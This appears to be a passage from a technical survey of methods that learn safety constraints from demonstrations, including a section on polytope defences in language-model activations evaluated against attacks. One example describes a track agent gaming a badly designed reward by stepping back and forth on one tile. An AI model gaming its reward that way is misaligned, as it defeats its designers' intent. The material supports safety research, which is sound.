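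Because people rarely drive optimally, the researchers also tried human runs recorded in a driving simulator. They treated any run with a cost below 90 per cent of the human's as certainly unsafe, and lowered the probability of being unsafe steadily to zero for runs that cost as much as the human's. The errors were larger than in any of their other experiments. In an easier case, one computer-planned run over hilly ground was enough to recover the steepest slope on which a robot would not slip, because the engineer had already specified that the constraint was on slope.

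The grid is the main obstacle to using this method on complex machines. Dividing each joint's range into ten for a seven-jointed arm would give ten million cells. A year later, Chou, Ozay and Berenson's *Learning Parametric Constraints in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* replaced the cells with a few boxes whose edges the program has to find, and the equations of motion with a simulator. The program can classify a state as safe, unsafe or undecided. Its guarantees fail if it uses too few boxes, and the data cannot show how many are enough, because the demonstrators may never have come near part of the unsafe region.

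### Choosing the likeliest constraint

When several constraints fit the evidence, the integer program has no principled way to prefer one. Scobee and Sastry rank them by how likely they make the demonstrations. They assume that a demonstrator usually, but not always, chooses runs with a high total reward $R$. Under a constraint $C$, the probability of an allowed run $\tau$ is

$$P(\tau\mid C)=\frac{e^{R(\tau)}}{\sum_{\tau'\ \text{allowed by}\ C} e^{R(\tau')}} .$$

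A constraint that allows the demonstrated runs does not change the numerator of their likelihood, but it can make them more likely by removing other runs from the sum in the denominator. The most likely constraint is therefore the one that removes the most probability without forbidding a demonstrated run. Taken literally, this rule always favours forbidding every state and action that the demonstrations do not contain.

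To avoid that result, the algorithm adds one prohibition at a time. At each step it forbids the state, action or feature that removes the most remaining probability, and it stops when the fit improves by less than a set threshold. The prohibitions chosen by this greedy procedure remove at least 63 per cent as much probability as the best possible set of the same size.

The procedure can still fail badly with one demonstration. Suppose runs on the floor may last at most six steps. This allows 32 routes from (1,3) to (5,3), including some that double back. The straight route has a probability of 19 per cent, and each of the others has 2.6 per cent. The only recorded run follows row 4. Forbidding the water at (3,3) would remove 79 per cent of the probability, but forbidding (2,3) or (4,3) would remove 84 per cent, so the algorithm starts with one of these dry cells. It forbids the other one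 next, and then a cell in row 2 to exclude the matching detour below the water. The recorded run is now the only one left, so the fit is perfect and the algorithm stops, having forbidden three dry cells and left the water open.

Eight recordings, one for each dry six-step route, would fix this. Together, these routes pass through (2,3), (4,3) and every cell of the two detours, so forbidding (3,3) removes all the other routes at once and the algorithm correctly stops there.

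Scobee and Sastry saw the same dependence on coverage in a 9 by 9 grid. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a low threshold, the learned constraints matched the recorded behaviour closely, but many of them were false. With 100 demonstrations, the algorithm found most of the true constraints but missed a ban on moving diagonally up and left, because the goal was to the right and the agent would rarely have made that move even without the ban.

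They also recorded 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor, and estimated the reward from earlier walks across the empty room. The algorithm detected the obstacle, but missed some of its cells and forbade three that were free. Every volunteer had to avoid the obstacle, because the algorithm could not forbid a cell that anyone had entered.

### From a list of states to a neural network

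Scobee and Sastry's algorithm needs a finite list of states and a model of how actions lead from one to another. Anwar and colleagues removed both requirements with inverse constrained reinforcement learning, or ICRL, a name that now also covers the whole family of methods. A neural network gives each step a score $\zeta(s,a)$ between 0 for forbidden and 1 for allowed, and a run's score is the product of its steps' scores. Training alternates between two stages:

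1. Train a policy to maximise the known reward while avoiding steps with low scores.
2. Compare $M$ runs of that policy, $\hat\tau_j$, with the $N$ demonstrations, $\tau_i$, and adjust the network in the direction

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\nabla\ln\zeta(\tau_i)\;-\;\frac1M\sum_{j=1}^{M}\nabla\ln\zeta(\hat\tau_j).$$

The first sum raises the scores of steps in the demonstrations, and the second lowers the scores of steps in the policy's runs. A step that appears equally often in both keeps its score.

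In the floor example, the first policy drives straight through the water, so the scores of (2,3), (3,3) and (4,3) all fall. The next policy has to make a detour, and it uses the routes above and below the water because they are equally short. The demonstrator only used row 4, so the scores in row 2 fall as well, although nothing in the demonstrations shows that row 2 is dangerous. They fall only because the policy goes there more often than the demonstrator did, and training keeps reducing such differences until the two behave alike.

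Anwar and colleagues counter this with an extra term that pulls every score towards 1, which favours the smallest constraint that explains the recordings. The term does not distinguish dangerous cells from cells the demonstrator happened to skip. In *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, Peng and Billard (2024) point out that the two sums push the scores in opposite directions where the policy and the demonstrator visit the same states. This slows training and can lead the network to forbid states that the demonstrations show to be safe.

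In one of Anwar and colleagues' experiments, the method learned a constraint from an expert who gave up reward, even though the higher-earning behavior was not dangerous. An agent on a rectangular track earned 3 points whenever it drove onto certain tiles. The designers wanted it to drive laps, but it could earn more by stepping back and forth on one tile. The constraint learned from the expert, who drove laps, made the agent drive laps too. This usefully corrected a badly designed reward, but it also means an engineer cannot assume that everything such a constraint forbids is dangerous.

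ICRL learns by running policies, so it needs a simulator for training. Its first policies don't account for the constraint and violate it freely. The formula for the probability of a run is exact only when actions have predictable results.

### Treating the policy's runs as unlabelled

A run that scores better on the task than the demonstrations contains at least one unsafe step, and usually many safe ones. Peng and Billard therefore treat its steps as unlabelled and only the demonstrated steps as known examples, all of them safe. Learning from positive (here, safe) and unlabelled examples is an established branch of machine learning, but many of its methods assume that the known examples are a random sample of all the positive ones. Here that would require the demonstrator and the policy to spread their time over the safe area in much the same way, which Peng and Billard consider unrealistic.

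Their method also alternates between training a policy and updating the constraint, but it updates the constraint differently. It keeps only the policy's runs that earn clearly more reward than a demonstration from the same starting point. For each state in those runs, it measures the average distance to the $k$ nearest demonstrated states. It treats states whose average exceeds a threshold $d_r$ as reliably unsafe and trains an ordinary classifier to separate them from the demonstrated states. The other states in those runs get no label and do not affect the classifier. The method also keeps the unsafe states from earlier rounds.

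On the floor, with $k=3$ and distance measured in moves, the water at (3,3) is on average 1.67 moves from the nearest three cells of the row 4 crossing, while (2,3) and (4,3) average 1.33. A threshold of 1.5 would select only the water. But it would still select (3,3) if the water were at (2,3), because the calculation uses distance from the demonstrations as a substitute for danger.

The threshold therefore determines how cautious the result is. At zero, the method forbids nearly everything the demonstrator did not visit, as unrestricted maximum likelihood does. Peng and Billard describe $d_r$ as the user's belief about the size of the unsafe region and say it can be tricky to choose. For positions in space, it is roughly the gap between the demonstrations and the obstacle. The threshold has no such natural meaning when the state mixes positions, angles and speeds, so they rescale each quantity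 and mark a fixed percentage of the most distant states as unsafe.

In one of their tests, a robot had to reach a target without passing near or over some cups. The learned region fitted two arrangements of cups, and the researchers then used it to train policies, which they tested with shifted starting points and goals. *Learning Constraint Network from Demonstrations via Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Memory Replay* (2024) describes a related method without the distance step. It trains a classifier to separate demonstrated states from unlabelled ones, then moves the cut-off to allow for unlabelled states that are safe.

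### Rehearsing the alternatives in a learned model

All the neural methods so far let a policy practise, which isn't feasible if there is no simulator and violations are harmful. *Learning Constraints from Offline Demonstrations via Superior Distribution Correction Estimation* (Quan, Xu and Liu, 2024) introduces ICSDICE, which works only from stored data. It estimates how a policy that earns more reward than the expert would behave, and infers the constraint from that. However, it needs more than the expert's data. Runs from policies that may have broken the constraint must also have already been collected.

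In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues published a method that infers the constraint from the expert's safe runs alone. Its name, CF-KKT, combines "counterfactual" with the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, a set of equations that the solution of a smooth constrained problem normally satisfies. Suppose a robot earns more the further right it goes, yet it stops at position 3. The reward is still rising there, so stopping can be optimal only if a constraint blocks the way. If $c\le 0$ means safe and $c>0$ unsafe, the conditions are, leaving out the terms for the robot's dynamics,

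$$\nabla r=\lambda\nabla c,\qquad \lambda\ge 0,\qquad c\le 0,\qquad \lambda c=0 .$$

Away from the boundary, $c$ is negative, so $\lambda$ must be zero and the expert must have had no small change available that would earn more. If the reward could still rise, the expert must have been at the boundary. Papadimitriou and Li (2023), in *Constraint Inference in Control Tasks from Expert Demonstrations via Inverse Optimization*, used these conditions to find straight-line limits for systems with known linear dynamics. CF-KKT uses neural networks for both the dynamics and the constraint, and proceeds as follows:

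1. Train a network on the expert's recordings to predict the next state from the current state and action.
2. Take a stretch of 24 steps from a recording, add random noise to the actions in 64 different ways, and predict where each version would lead.
3. Score each version by its reward over the stretch plus an estimate of the reward still to come from its last state. Keep it if it beats the expert's own actions, scored with the same model.
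4. Train the constraint network so that its average value over each kept version is clearly positive. At the same time, keep its values on the expert's steps at or below zero and make those steps satisfy the conditions above as closely as possible.

Step 3 needs the estimate of later reward. Four steps into the crossing along row 4, the robot has earned −4 and is still two steps from the goal. A robot on the straight line has also earned −4 but has reached the goal. Without the estimate, the two would tie and the algorithm would discard the most informative alternative.

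A lemma justifies keeping the versions that beat the expert. For a stretch of $H$ steps with actions $u$, let

$$J(u)=G(u)+\gamma^{H}\,V^*(x_H),$$

where $G(u)$ is the total discounted reward of the $H$ steps, $x_H$ is the state they lead to, and $V^*(x_H)$ is the most reward that any safe continuation can earn from there, or minus infinity if there is none. If $J(u)$ is greater than the expert's value, at least one of the $H$ steps is unsafe. To see why, suppose that all of them were safe. Following them with the best safe continuation would give a complete safe run that earns more than the expert's, but the expert's run was the best safe one.

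The lemma assumes a perfect expert, an exact model and the exact $V^*$. In practice, the model and the estimate of later reward both come from the expert's data, and either can be wrong where the noisy versions move away from that data. Zhang and colleagues checked the kept versions against the true constraints in five simulated robot tasks. Between 92 and 100 per cent of them contained a violation, so the selection rule works well on these tasks.

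The lemma guarantees only that at least one step in the stretch is unsafe, but the training raises the constraint's average over the whole stretch. In the floor example, this would raise the values of (2,3) and (4,3) along with the water's. On the robot tasks, between 75 and 100 per cent of the states in the kept versions were unsafe, so averaging did limited harm. It would do more harm on a task where a long detour avoids a small hazard.

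### How well CF-KKT performed

Zhang and colleagues first tested the method in four two-dimensional mazes with hidden obstacles. They measured overlap as the area shared by the learned and true unsafe regions, divided by the total area the two regions cover. CF-KKT averaged 0.707, compared with 0.425 for ICSDICE and 0.379 for SMODICE, an imitation method that they adapted to produce a constraint. For every method, they counted the highest-scoring 15 per cent of positions as unsafe. The comparison therefore shows which method ranks positions best, but not whether it would locate the boundary correctly without that preset cutoff.

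A planner that used the learned maps still entered the obstacles. In the zigzag maze, it spent 9.3 per cent of its steps inside them with CF-KKT's map and 20.9 per cent with ICSDICE's. Part of this came from the planner itself, which cut across obstacle corners on 6 per cent of steps even with the true map.

The five robot tasks used the MuJoCo simulator. The table shows the average number of unsafe steps per 1,000-step episode and the share of states in CF-KKT's kept versions that were truly unsafe.

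| Robot | What is forbidden | Unsafe steps, ICSDICE | Unsafe steps, CF-KKT | Reduction | Truly unsafe states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | Forward speed above 0.5 | 87.5 | 2.8 | 96.8% | 85% |
| Ant | Fast movement of four joints | 82.3 | 15.3 | 81.4% | 100% |
| Hopper | Large foot angle | 110.6 | 17.6 | 84.1% | 75% |
| HalfCheetah | Going further back than −3 | 83.0 | 54.3 | 34.6% | 87% |
| Walker2d | Forward speed above 1 | 170.1 | 74.3 | 56.3% | 97% |

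CF-KKT was safer than ICSDICE on every task and also earned more reward on the second and third. The Walker2d still broke its speed limit on about one step in 13. The two tasks with speed limits suit the counterfactual inference unusually well because their reward increases with speed, so earning more than the expert usually means going too fast.

The learned constraints were also too strict. On a mixed dataset of safe and unsafe steps, they admitted fewer steps than the true constraint did on all five tasks. For the Hopper, they admitted 24 per cent of steps when 45 per cent were safe. Constraints trained on the counterfactuals alone rejected every step, which left the agent unable to do its task. Those trained on the optimality conditions alone usually admitted too many. The counterfactuals are good for ranking states by danger, but placing the boundary sensibly also requires the optimality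 conditions on the expert's steps.

CF-KKT learned its constraint from safe runs only, but its evaluation still relied on the mixed dataset. To measure unsafe steps and reward, Zhang and colleagues trained a policy for each method with the help of 200,000 steps from that dataset, after removing those that the learned constraint rejected. An engineer who had only safe runs would need another way to train the policy.

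The method also requires the true reward function and its slopes, meaning how the reward changes with small changes in state and action. Replacing the true reward with a network trained to predict it increased unsafe steps on all five tasks, for instance from 54.3 to 133.5 on HalfCheetah. Training the network to match the true reward's slopes as well reduced the HalfCheetah figure to 51.1, but someone who can supply those slopes already knows the reward.

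The dataset is also fairly large. Each robot task had 50 expert runs with about 50,000 transitions in total, where a transition is one step with its resulting state, and each maze had about 30,000. Much less data is enough if the engineer knows the form of the rule and is missing only one number. Zhang and colleagues combined a learned model of the dynamics with an integer program to find that number from a single expert run per robot. They estimated a HalfCheetah's limit of −3 as −2.98 and recovered the exact radius of an obstacle in a quadcopter's path. For the Ant, they estimated the same limit of −3 as −2.05, which would keep the robot out of a strip of safe ground. They link this error to the Ant's demonstration, which satisfied the optimality conditions less closely than the others.

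## Using several tasks to separate the constraint from the goal

The crossing along row 4 shows that at least one cell on the straight line is wet, but not which one. Recordings of other errands on the same floor can show which, without anyone planning a special run to test the cells. Suppose one demonstrator drives straight down column 2, from (2,5) to (2,1), and another drives straight down column 4. Neither gives up any reward, so these two runs alone reveal no prohibition. But they pass through (2,3) and (4,3), so both cells are dry, and the wet cell must be (3,3).

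This inference depends on knowing what the demonstrators wanted. A learner that forbade every unvisited cell would learn much less from the same recordings. The three runs enter 15 cells, so it would forbid the other ten, even though nine of them are dry. Under that rule, a robot could never reach (1,1), and it would need eight steps instead of two to get from (2,1) to (4,1), because it would have to go up to row 4 and back down.

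### One constraint, many policies

Multi-task inverse constraint learning, the method of Kim and colleagues, looks for a single constraint that explains how experts behave on $K$ tasks. It needs each task's reward $r^k$ and some runs by that task's expert, $\pi_E^k$. The tasks must have the same dynamics and constraint.

The method is a game in the mathematical sense. One policy player per task chooses a policy $\pi^k$ and tries to do at least as well as the expert. A single constraint player chooses a cost function $c$ from a set of candidates $\mathcal F_c$ and tries to make the policies look worse than the experts. If $J(\pi,f)$ is the expected total of $f$ over a run of policy $\pi$, the objective is

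$$\max_{c\in\mathcal F_c}\ \min_{\pi^{1},\dots,\pi^{K}}\ \max_{\lambda^{1},\dots,\lambda^{K}>0}\ \sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big[J(\pi_E^k,\ r^k-\lambda^k c)-J(\pi^k,\ r^k-\lambda^k c)\Big].$$

Each term is the expert's reward minus the policy's reward, plus $\lambda^k$ times the policy's excess cost. In the crossing task, the expert's reward is −6. If $c$ is 1 for the water and $\lambda$ is 2.4, the straight route's reward minus its weighted cost is −6.4, so the term is 0.4. Going round makes the term 0, which is better for the policy player. Each task has its own weight $\lambda^k$, so the weight can be near zero in the column tasks, where obeying the constraint doesn't reduce the reward.

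The algorithm proceeds as follows:

1. Discard every candidate constraint under which any expert's expected total cost is above zero.
2. For each task, train a policy to maximise the reward while keeping its total cost under the current constraint at or below zero.
3. Choose the remaining candidate that gives the policies from all rounds so far the highest average cost compared with the experts. A regularising term stops the choice from changing too abruptly.
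4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, then keep the constraint that does best on separate validation data.

On the floor, if costs cannot be negative, step 1 sets the cost of all 15 visited cells to zero. The first crossing policy drives straight through the water, and step 3 can assign a positive cost only to (3,3). Step 3 also includes the earlier policies because later ones avoid the water, so comparing with the newest policy alone would give no reason to keep the ban.

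The method can still forbid too much. As in single-task learning, a policy may detour below the water instead of above it, and step 3 then favours also forbidding the dry cell (3,2). Another recorded errand along row 2 would prevent this. The dry corners are less of a problem, since a policy pursuing these rewards has no reason to go there. But many learning algorithms encourage randomness, and Kim and colleagues point out that when a policy has some chance of going everywhere, there is an incentive to forbid everywhere the expert didn't go.

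The experts must be safe but need not be optimal. In a single-task test, Kim and colleagues added random noise to the actions of an expert controlling the Ant robot. The learned constraint no longer matched the true one exactly, but a policy trained under it got more reward than the expert and was just as safe. The method needs only ordinary reinforcement learning, repeated many times, so it can handle machines too complex for the sampling and integer programs of Chou and colleagues.

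### How many tasks are enough?

Kim and colleagues give a condition for recovering the constraint exactly. They describe each policy by a list $\rho$ of how often it takes each action in each state. The policy's total cost is the sum of these frequencies, weighted by the costs. All policies whose total cost equals the limit lie on a flat surface perpendicular to the list of costs. Just as three points determine a plane in space, enough experts on this surface determine the surface, and therefore the costs, apart from their overall scale.

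The condition is very demanding. It requires a distinct optimal expert for every pair of state and action, which for the floor would mean 100 experts. The constraint must reduce every expert's reward, and no expert's frequencies may be a mixture of the others'. Every expert must also take every available action with some probability. This last requirement rules out outright bans, because an expert who sometimes takes every action will sometimes drive into the water. The condition makes more sense for a limit on an average, such as average speed, where slow steps can make up for fast ones.

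Kim and colleagues consider exact recovery an unnecessary goal, because the costs only have to be right in places where a reward might take the agent. Their weaker guarantee assumes that the training tasks and future tasks are independent draws from one distribution. With enough tasks, one of the constraints found by the algorithm leads to policies that are, on average over tasks, almost as safe as the experts and almost as well rewarded. For runs of $T$ steps, the constants in their proof put the number of tasks needed to estimate every candidate's average excess cost to within $\varepsilon$, with probability at least $1-\delta$, at

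$$K\ \ge\ \frac{2T^2}{\varepsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{2|\mathcal F_c|}{\delta}.$$

With 1,000 candidates, ten-step runs, an error of one unit of cost and 95 per cent confidence, this gives about 2,120 tasks. As with the bound on labelled runs, fewer may be enough. The guarantee also covers only the average across tasks. If one errand in a hundred passes a second puddle, a constraint that misses this puddle has almost the same average cost as one that includes it, but it doesn't protect the robot on that errand from the puddle.

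### Ten routes through a maze

Kim and colleagues' multi-task experiment used ten tasks. A simulated Ant had to cross a maze on a 10 by 10 grid, from the top left or bottom left to one of the ten cells in the rightmost column. It could walk through walls, but each step through one counted as a violation. The learner knew the ten goals but not where the walls were. The expert runs came from a planner, which chose a sequence of cells, and a set of controllers, which each moved the Ant in one compass direction.

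A constraint network trained on a single task learned nonexistent walls that would have blocked more than half of the ten tasks. Training ten separate networks and combining their outputs, by average or maximum, did not work either. One network trained on all ten tasks together approximately recovered the maze. After a single round of the algorithm, the policies matched the experts' reward and safety.

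In the floor example, combining constraints after they have been learned separately fails. A learner that has seen only the crossing may forbid (2,3), which is dry, and taking the maximum keeps that error even if the learner for column 2 allows the cell. Taking the minimum would not help, because the column learners may not have learned to forbid the water. Joint training can use the detour and the column runs as evidence about the same cost function.

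The researchers tested the policies on the same ten goals used in the demonstrations, so the experiment shows that several tasks resolve ambiguity but doesn't measure performance on a new goal. The picture of the recovered maze is also coarse. To draw it, they averaged the network's output over 100,000 points in each cell and applied a cut-off of 0.5, which would hide a small gap in a wall.

### Mixing safe policies

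Often nobody knows exactly what each demonstrator was trying to achieve. Two drivers at a junction may want different exits and prefer different speeds while following the same traffic rules. Lindner and colleagues designed CoCoRL (Convex Constraint Learning for Reinforcement Learning) for this situation. It requires a list of features $\mathbf f(s,a)$, numbers between 0 and 1 that describe each step, and assumes that every unknown cost is a weighted sum of these features. It does not require the rewards or a model of the dynamics.

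Suppose there are two features, one for speeding and one for driving too close to another car. Driver A speeds on 20 per cent of steps and never gets too close, so A is at the point (0.2, 0). Driver B never speeds but is too close on 20 per cent of steps, so B is at (0, 0.2). Driver C does neither and is at (0, 0). CoCoRL takes the convex hull of these points, the smallest shape without dents that contains them, which here is a triangle. The triangle includes a policy that speeds on 10 per cent of steps and gets too close on 10 per cent.

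If the demonstrators are safe, so is every policy in the hull. Let $\mathbf f(\pi)$ be a policy's average discounted feature totals, and let $\phi$ and $\xi$ be the weights and limit of one of the unknown constraints.

1. The cost of a step is $\phi\cdot\mathbf f(s,a)$. Adding up steps and averaging over runs does not change the weights, so the policy's expected total cost is $\phi\cdot\mathbf f(\pi)$.
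2. Each demonstrator's policy $\pi_i$ is safe, so $\phi\cdot\mathbf f(\pi_i)\le\xi$.
3. A policy in the hull has features $\mathbf f(\pi)=\sum_i w_i\,\mathbf f(\pi_i)$, where the weights $w_i$ are not negative and add up to 1.
4. Its cost is therefore

$$\phi\cdot\mathbf f(\pi)=\sum_i w_i\,\phi\cdot\mathbf f(\pi_i)\ \le\ \sum_i w_i\,\xi=\xi .$$

The proof works for any $\phi$ and $\xi$, so it covers all the constraints even if we don't know how many there are. It doesn't require the demonstrators to be good at their tasks. But the constraints only limit averages, so a "safe" policy may still collide occasionally. In practice, CoCoRL also has to estimate these averages from a finite number of runs, so the guarantee allows a small excess over the limits, which shrinks as the number of runs grows.

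CoCoRL turns each side of the hull into a cost function with a limit. One side of the triangle becomes the rule that the two shares may total at most 0.2. A standard constrained algorithm can then maximise any new reward under these rules.

If the true limits are 0.2 for each feature separately, a policy at (0.15, 0.15) is safe, but the triangle excludes it. The three drivers' behaviour fits a limit of 0.2 on the two features combined just as well, and that limit would forbid the policy. Lindner and colleagues prove that for any policy outside the hull, there are constraints that fit all the demonstrations and make the policy unsafe, so a learner can permit such a policy only by making further assumptions.

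More varied demonstrators enlarge the hull. Driver D, who is in a hurry, speeds and gets too close as much as the two limits allow. This adds the point (0.2, 0.2) and completes the square of legal policies. If rewards are also weighted sums of the features, optimal demonstrators are at corners of the safe set, so the hull eventually includes every corner that matters. Suppose the safe set has four corners and a new agent's reward is drawn from the same distribution as the demonstrators' rewards. The formula in Lindner and colleagues then gives 349 demonstrations for a 95 per cent chance that the agent loses nothing by staying in the hull.

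If the demonstrators are optimal, we can also prove that some policies are unsafe. A policy at (0.25, 0.25) would have suited driver D even better, so a constraint must rule it out. We can't tell from the demonstrations whether a policy at (0.25, 0.05) is safe. Lindner and colleagues suggest that an algorithm could start from such policies when choosing what to ask about next.

### Grid and junction tests

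The grids had 20 goal cells, ten restricted cells and four limits on the use of the restricted cells. CoCoRL returned safe policies throughout and approached the best safe reward as the number of demonstrations grew, even when the goals moved. Three versions of inverse reinforcement learning, which express the shared constraint as a penalty, all produced unsafe policies, including one that was given the demonstrators' true rewards.

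In the junction test, the demonstrators only turned, while the new agent had to go straight. The hidden rules allowed speeding on at most 20 per cent of steps, driving too close on 20 per cent, being off the road on 10 per cent and colliding on 5 per cent. Each simulated driver had its own preferred speed and heading.

CoCoRL needed about 200 demonstrations to earn a high return. With fewer, the hull was often too small for the optimiser, which relies on random trials, to find a policy inside it. The agent therefore sometimes fell back on standing still, which earned nothing. Any policy the optimiser found in the hull was safe, but with few demonstrations, part of CoCoRL's safety record comes from cars that never entered the junction. This fallback works only if an engineer knows in advance that stopping is safe, which is not the case on a motorway.

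The agents trained by inverse reinforcement learning usually avoided collisions (colliding also reduced their reward) but ignored the speed limit and the safe distance. They broke the rules much more often when the goal changed. Lindner and colleagues think the learned penalty was probably the wrong size for the new reward.

### Can a mixture do anything new?

Kim and colleagues object that CoCoRL makes the agent replay what the experts did, so it cannot generalise meaningfully and may do very badly on a new task. The grid experiments support this objection. In them, the features recorded how often the agent took each action in each cell, and the reward was a weighted sum of these features. A weighted sum over a hull always reaches its maximum at a corner, and each corner is a demonstrated policy. When only the goals changed, CoCoRL did exactly as well as a method that picked the best of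 the demonstrators' stored policies.

The same thing happens on the floor if the features count visits to each cell. With only the row 4 crossing to learn from, the hull is a single point, which includes one visit to (5,3). A robot sent to (5,4), the cell just before the end of that route, would have to stop one step early, so its visit counts would fall outside the hull.

At the junction, CoCoRL produced a policy that went straight, although no demonstrator had done so. This was possible because Lindner and colleagues restricted the features to the four kinds of unsafe event. Their simulator also had a feature for reaching the exit straight ahead. Every demonstration would have scored zero on that feature, so a hull that included it would have excluded every policy that reached that exit. They write that CoCoRL also works with all the features but then needs more, and more varied, demonstrations.

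Both methods therefore rely on someone's prior knowledge to generalise. CoCoRL needs an engineer to decide which features could matter for safety. Kim and colleagues' method needs the demonstrators' rewards and a set of candidate constraints that contains the true one. The proof that no larger set is safe applies only to a learner without such extra information, so it does not count against their method. If that information is wrong, their method loses its guarantee, whereas CoCoRL remains safe even under wrong assumptions about what the demonstrators wanted.

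To prove that one penalty may not work for two tasks, Lindner and colleagues use an example with one state and two actions, where the agent may choose each action at most half the time. The only safe policy is to choose each action with equal probability. In the first task both actions earn 1, so this policy is optimal only if both actions have the same penalty. In the second task the first action earns 0 and the second earns 1, so the second action's penalty must be larger by 1, and no fixed penalty can meet both conditions.

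Kim and colleagues reply that they scale the cost separately for each task, which does solve this example. If the second action costs 1 more than the first, a weight of 0 works for the first task and a weight of 1 for the second. But scaling fails if we add a third task in which only the first action earns a reward. The first action would then have to cost more than the second, and no positive weight can reverse their order. The example has two separate limits that restrict different tasks, so a single cost function is not enough, however the algorithm scales it. CoCoRL avoids this problem because its hull can have as many sides as necessary.

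### Safety polytopes in language models

Two of CoCoRL's designers have applied the same geometric idea to language models in *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (Chen, As and Krause, 2025). The state is the text so far, an action adds the next token (a word or part of one), and each user's request is in effect a new task. The features are the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally at one layer. The method looks for a polytope, a region with flat sides called facets, that contains the activations of safe texts and excludes those of unsafe ones.

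CoCoRL's way of building a hull is not practical here. The time it takes can grow as the number of examples raised to half the number of features, and two of the three models in the study have 4,096 features per layer. Chen and colleagues therefore treat the problem as classification. With features $\mathbf f$, facets $\phi_k$, limits $\xi_k$ and a margin $\kappa$, the main part of the training loss is

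$$\sum_{\text{safe}}\sum_{k}\max\big(0,\ \kappa+\phi_k\cdot\mathbf f-\xi_k\big)\;+\;\sum_{\text{unsafe}}\max\big(0,\ \kappa-\phi_z\cdot\mathbf f+\xi_z\big).$$

An extra layer, trained to keep most of its outputs at zero, first converts the activations into features that are easier to separate. A safe text then has to be inside every facet, while an unsafe one only has to be outside the facet $z$ assigned to it. CERES uses the same logic for its limits on a robot's actions.

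Before the model writes each token, the method checks whether the model's activations are inside the polytope. If they are not, it looks for the smallest change that would bring them inside, and the model continues from the changed activations. The model's weights stay the same.

This change of method gives up CoCoRL's safety guarantee. A convex hull contains only mixtures of safe policies, but a classifier's boundary lies somewhere between the safe and unsafe examples, so the classifier may accept unsafe behavior that falls in the gap. The method also needs unsafe examples, which CoCoRL does not. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their approach lacks a rigorous theory.

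They tested it against nine kinds of attack designed to make a model produce harmful text, after training on examples of the three most effective. The table shows the average share of attacks that succeeded.

| Model | Without the polytope | With the polytope |
|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 12.9% | 0.3% |
| Ministral-8B | 55.8% | 3.3% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 27.6% | 11.8% |

The method hardly changed scores on a general knowledge test, whereas a cruder alternative, refusing to answer whenever the activations were outside the polytope, cut Ministral's score from 63.4 to 28.5 per cent. However, Ministral often produced incoherent text when the method corrected it during an attack, so some of the drop in successful attacks may come from incoherent answers rather than sensible refusals. All three models are also small and old by the standards of 2026.

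An ordinary neural network classified texts more accurately than the polytope (97 per cent against 91 on Llama2), but it was a weaker defence when the researchers used it to correct activations in the same way. Individual facets also specialised in particular kinds of harm, such as kidnapping or bullying, although the only training labels were "safe" and "unsafe".

Chen and colleagues needed 20 to 30 facets before the defence stopped improving. In *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification*, Uehara, Imai and colleagues (2026) trained a separate polytope for each category of harm and used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a longer list of mostly zero values. On an instruction-tuned model, Qwen3.5-9B, two facets were the best choice for 12 of the 13 categories with results, and accuracy ranged from 95 to 99 per cent. Two facets did not always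 work as well on the smaller Qwen2-1.5B, where accuracy on child abuse fell from 93 per cent with five facets to 83 per cent with two. They tested the method only on classifying texts from the dataset they trained on, not against attacks.

### Safety that a crowd agrees on

People can also reveal a shared constraint by comparing runs instead of demonstrating them. In *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, Lin and Brown (2026) consider a group of people who each say which of two runs they prefer. Each person has a private goal, but they all want the agent to avoid the same unsafe steps. Nobody tells the learner the goals or which steps are unsafe.

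Suppose each person's reward for a run is the reward for their private goal minus a penalty $P$ for every unsafe step. If a run has $L$ steps and the private reward for each step is between $-R$ and $R$, the private rewards of two runs differ by at most $2LR$. When $P$ is larger than $2LR$, everyone prefers every safe run to every unsafe one. Lin and Brown prove that a single reward model trained on unlimited comparisons would then also rank every safe run above every unsafe one.

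Adding this learned reward to the reward for a new task is not enough, because the learned reward also contains the private goals. Lin and Brown prove that once one group supplies a large enough share of the comparisons, the learned reward ranks all runs exactly as that group does. With ten possible runs, a share above 90 per cent is always enough, and a smaller share is often enough. The learned reward would then pull an agent with a new goal towards the majority's old goal. Someone would also have to choose how much weight to give the learned reward.

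Their alternative learns skills without trying to separate the constraint from the goals. A neural network infers from each person's comparisons the kind of behaviour that person prefers, and the algorithm trains a policy, called a skill, for each kind. For a new task, a separate policy chooses which skill to use at every step, based only on the new reward. If every skill avoids unsafe steps, any sequence of skills does too. On the floor, a robot at (1,3) that has to reach (2,1) could start with the crossing skill, switch at (2,4) to the skill for driving down column 2, and arrive by a route that nobody demonstrated.

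The table compares this approach with adding the learned reward at equal weight. A reward of 1 equals that of an agent that was given the true safety rule, and a cost of 1 equals that of an agent that ignored safety. One version of the method learns a reward for each kind of person before training the skills, and the other learns the skills directly from the comparisons.

| Task | Added reward: reward | Added reward: cost | Skills via rewards: reward | Skills via rewards: cost | Direct skills: reward | Direct skills: cost |
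|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | 0.83 | 0.101 | 0.98 | 0.166 | 0.98 | 0.069 |
| Run | 1.00 | 0.000 | 0.95 | 0.000 | 0.97 | 0.000 |
| Circle | 1.09 | 0.000 | 0.90 | 0.000 | 0.91 | 0.000 |
| Ant | 0.77 | 0.078 | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.76 | 0.007 |
| Swimmer | 0.83 | 0.000 | 0.88 | 0.001 | 0.99 | 0.005 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.44 | 0.107 | 0.96 | 0.004 | 0.92 | 0.018 |

Adding the learned reward worked slightly better than using skills on Run and Circle, but much worse on HalfCheetah. The advantage of skills was clearer when one group supplied ten times as many comparisons as the others. The average reward and cost of the skill-based agents then worsened by less than 0.02, compared with at least 0.1 for added rewards. The test goals included some that no simulated person had held, so these experiments are better evidence about new goals than the maze is. The safety rule exists only in the skills,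 so the experiments don't produce a constraint that an engineer could inspect or give to a different algorithm.

Lin and Brown also tried a very small language task, in which an agent chose between two replies to a single question. An agent that pursued only the task reward scored 0.95 and had a safety cost of 0.24. The skill-based agent had no safety cost but scored 0.75.

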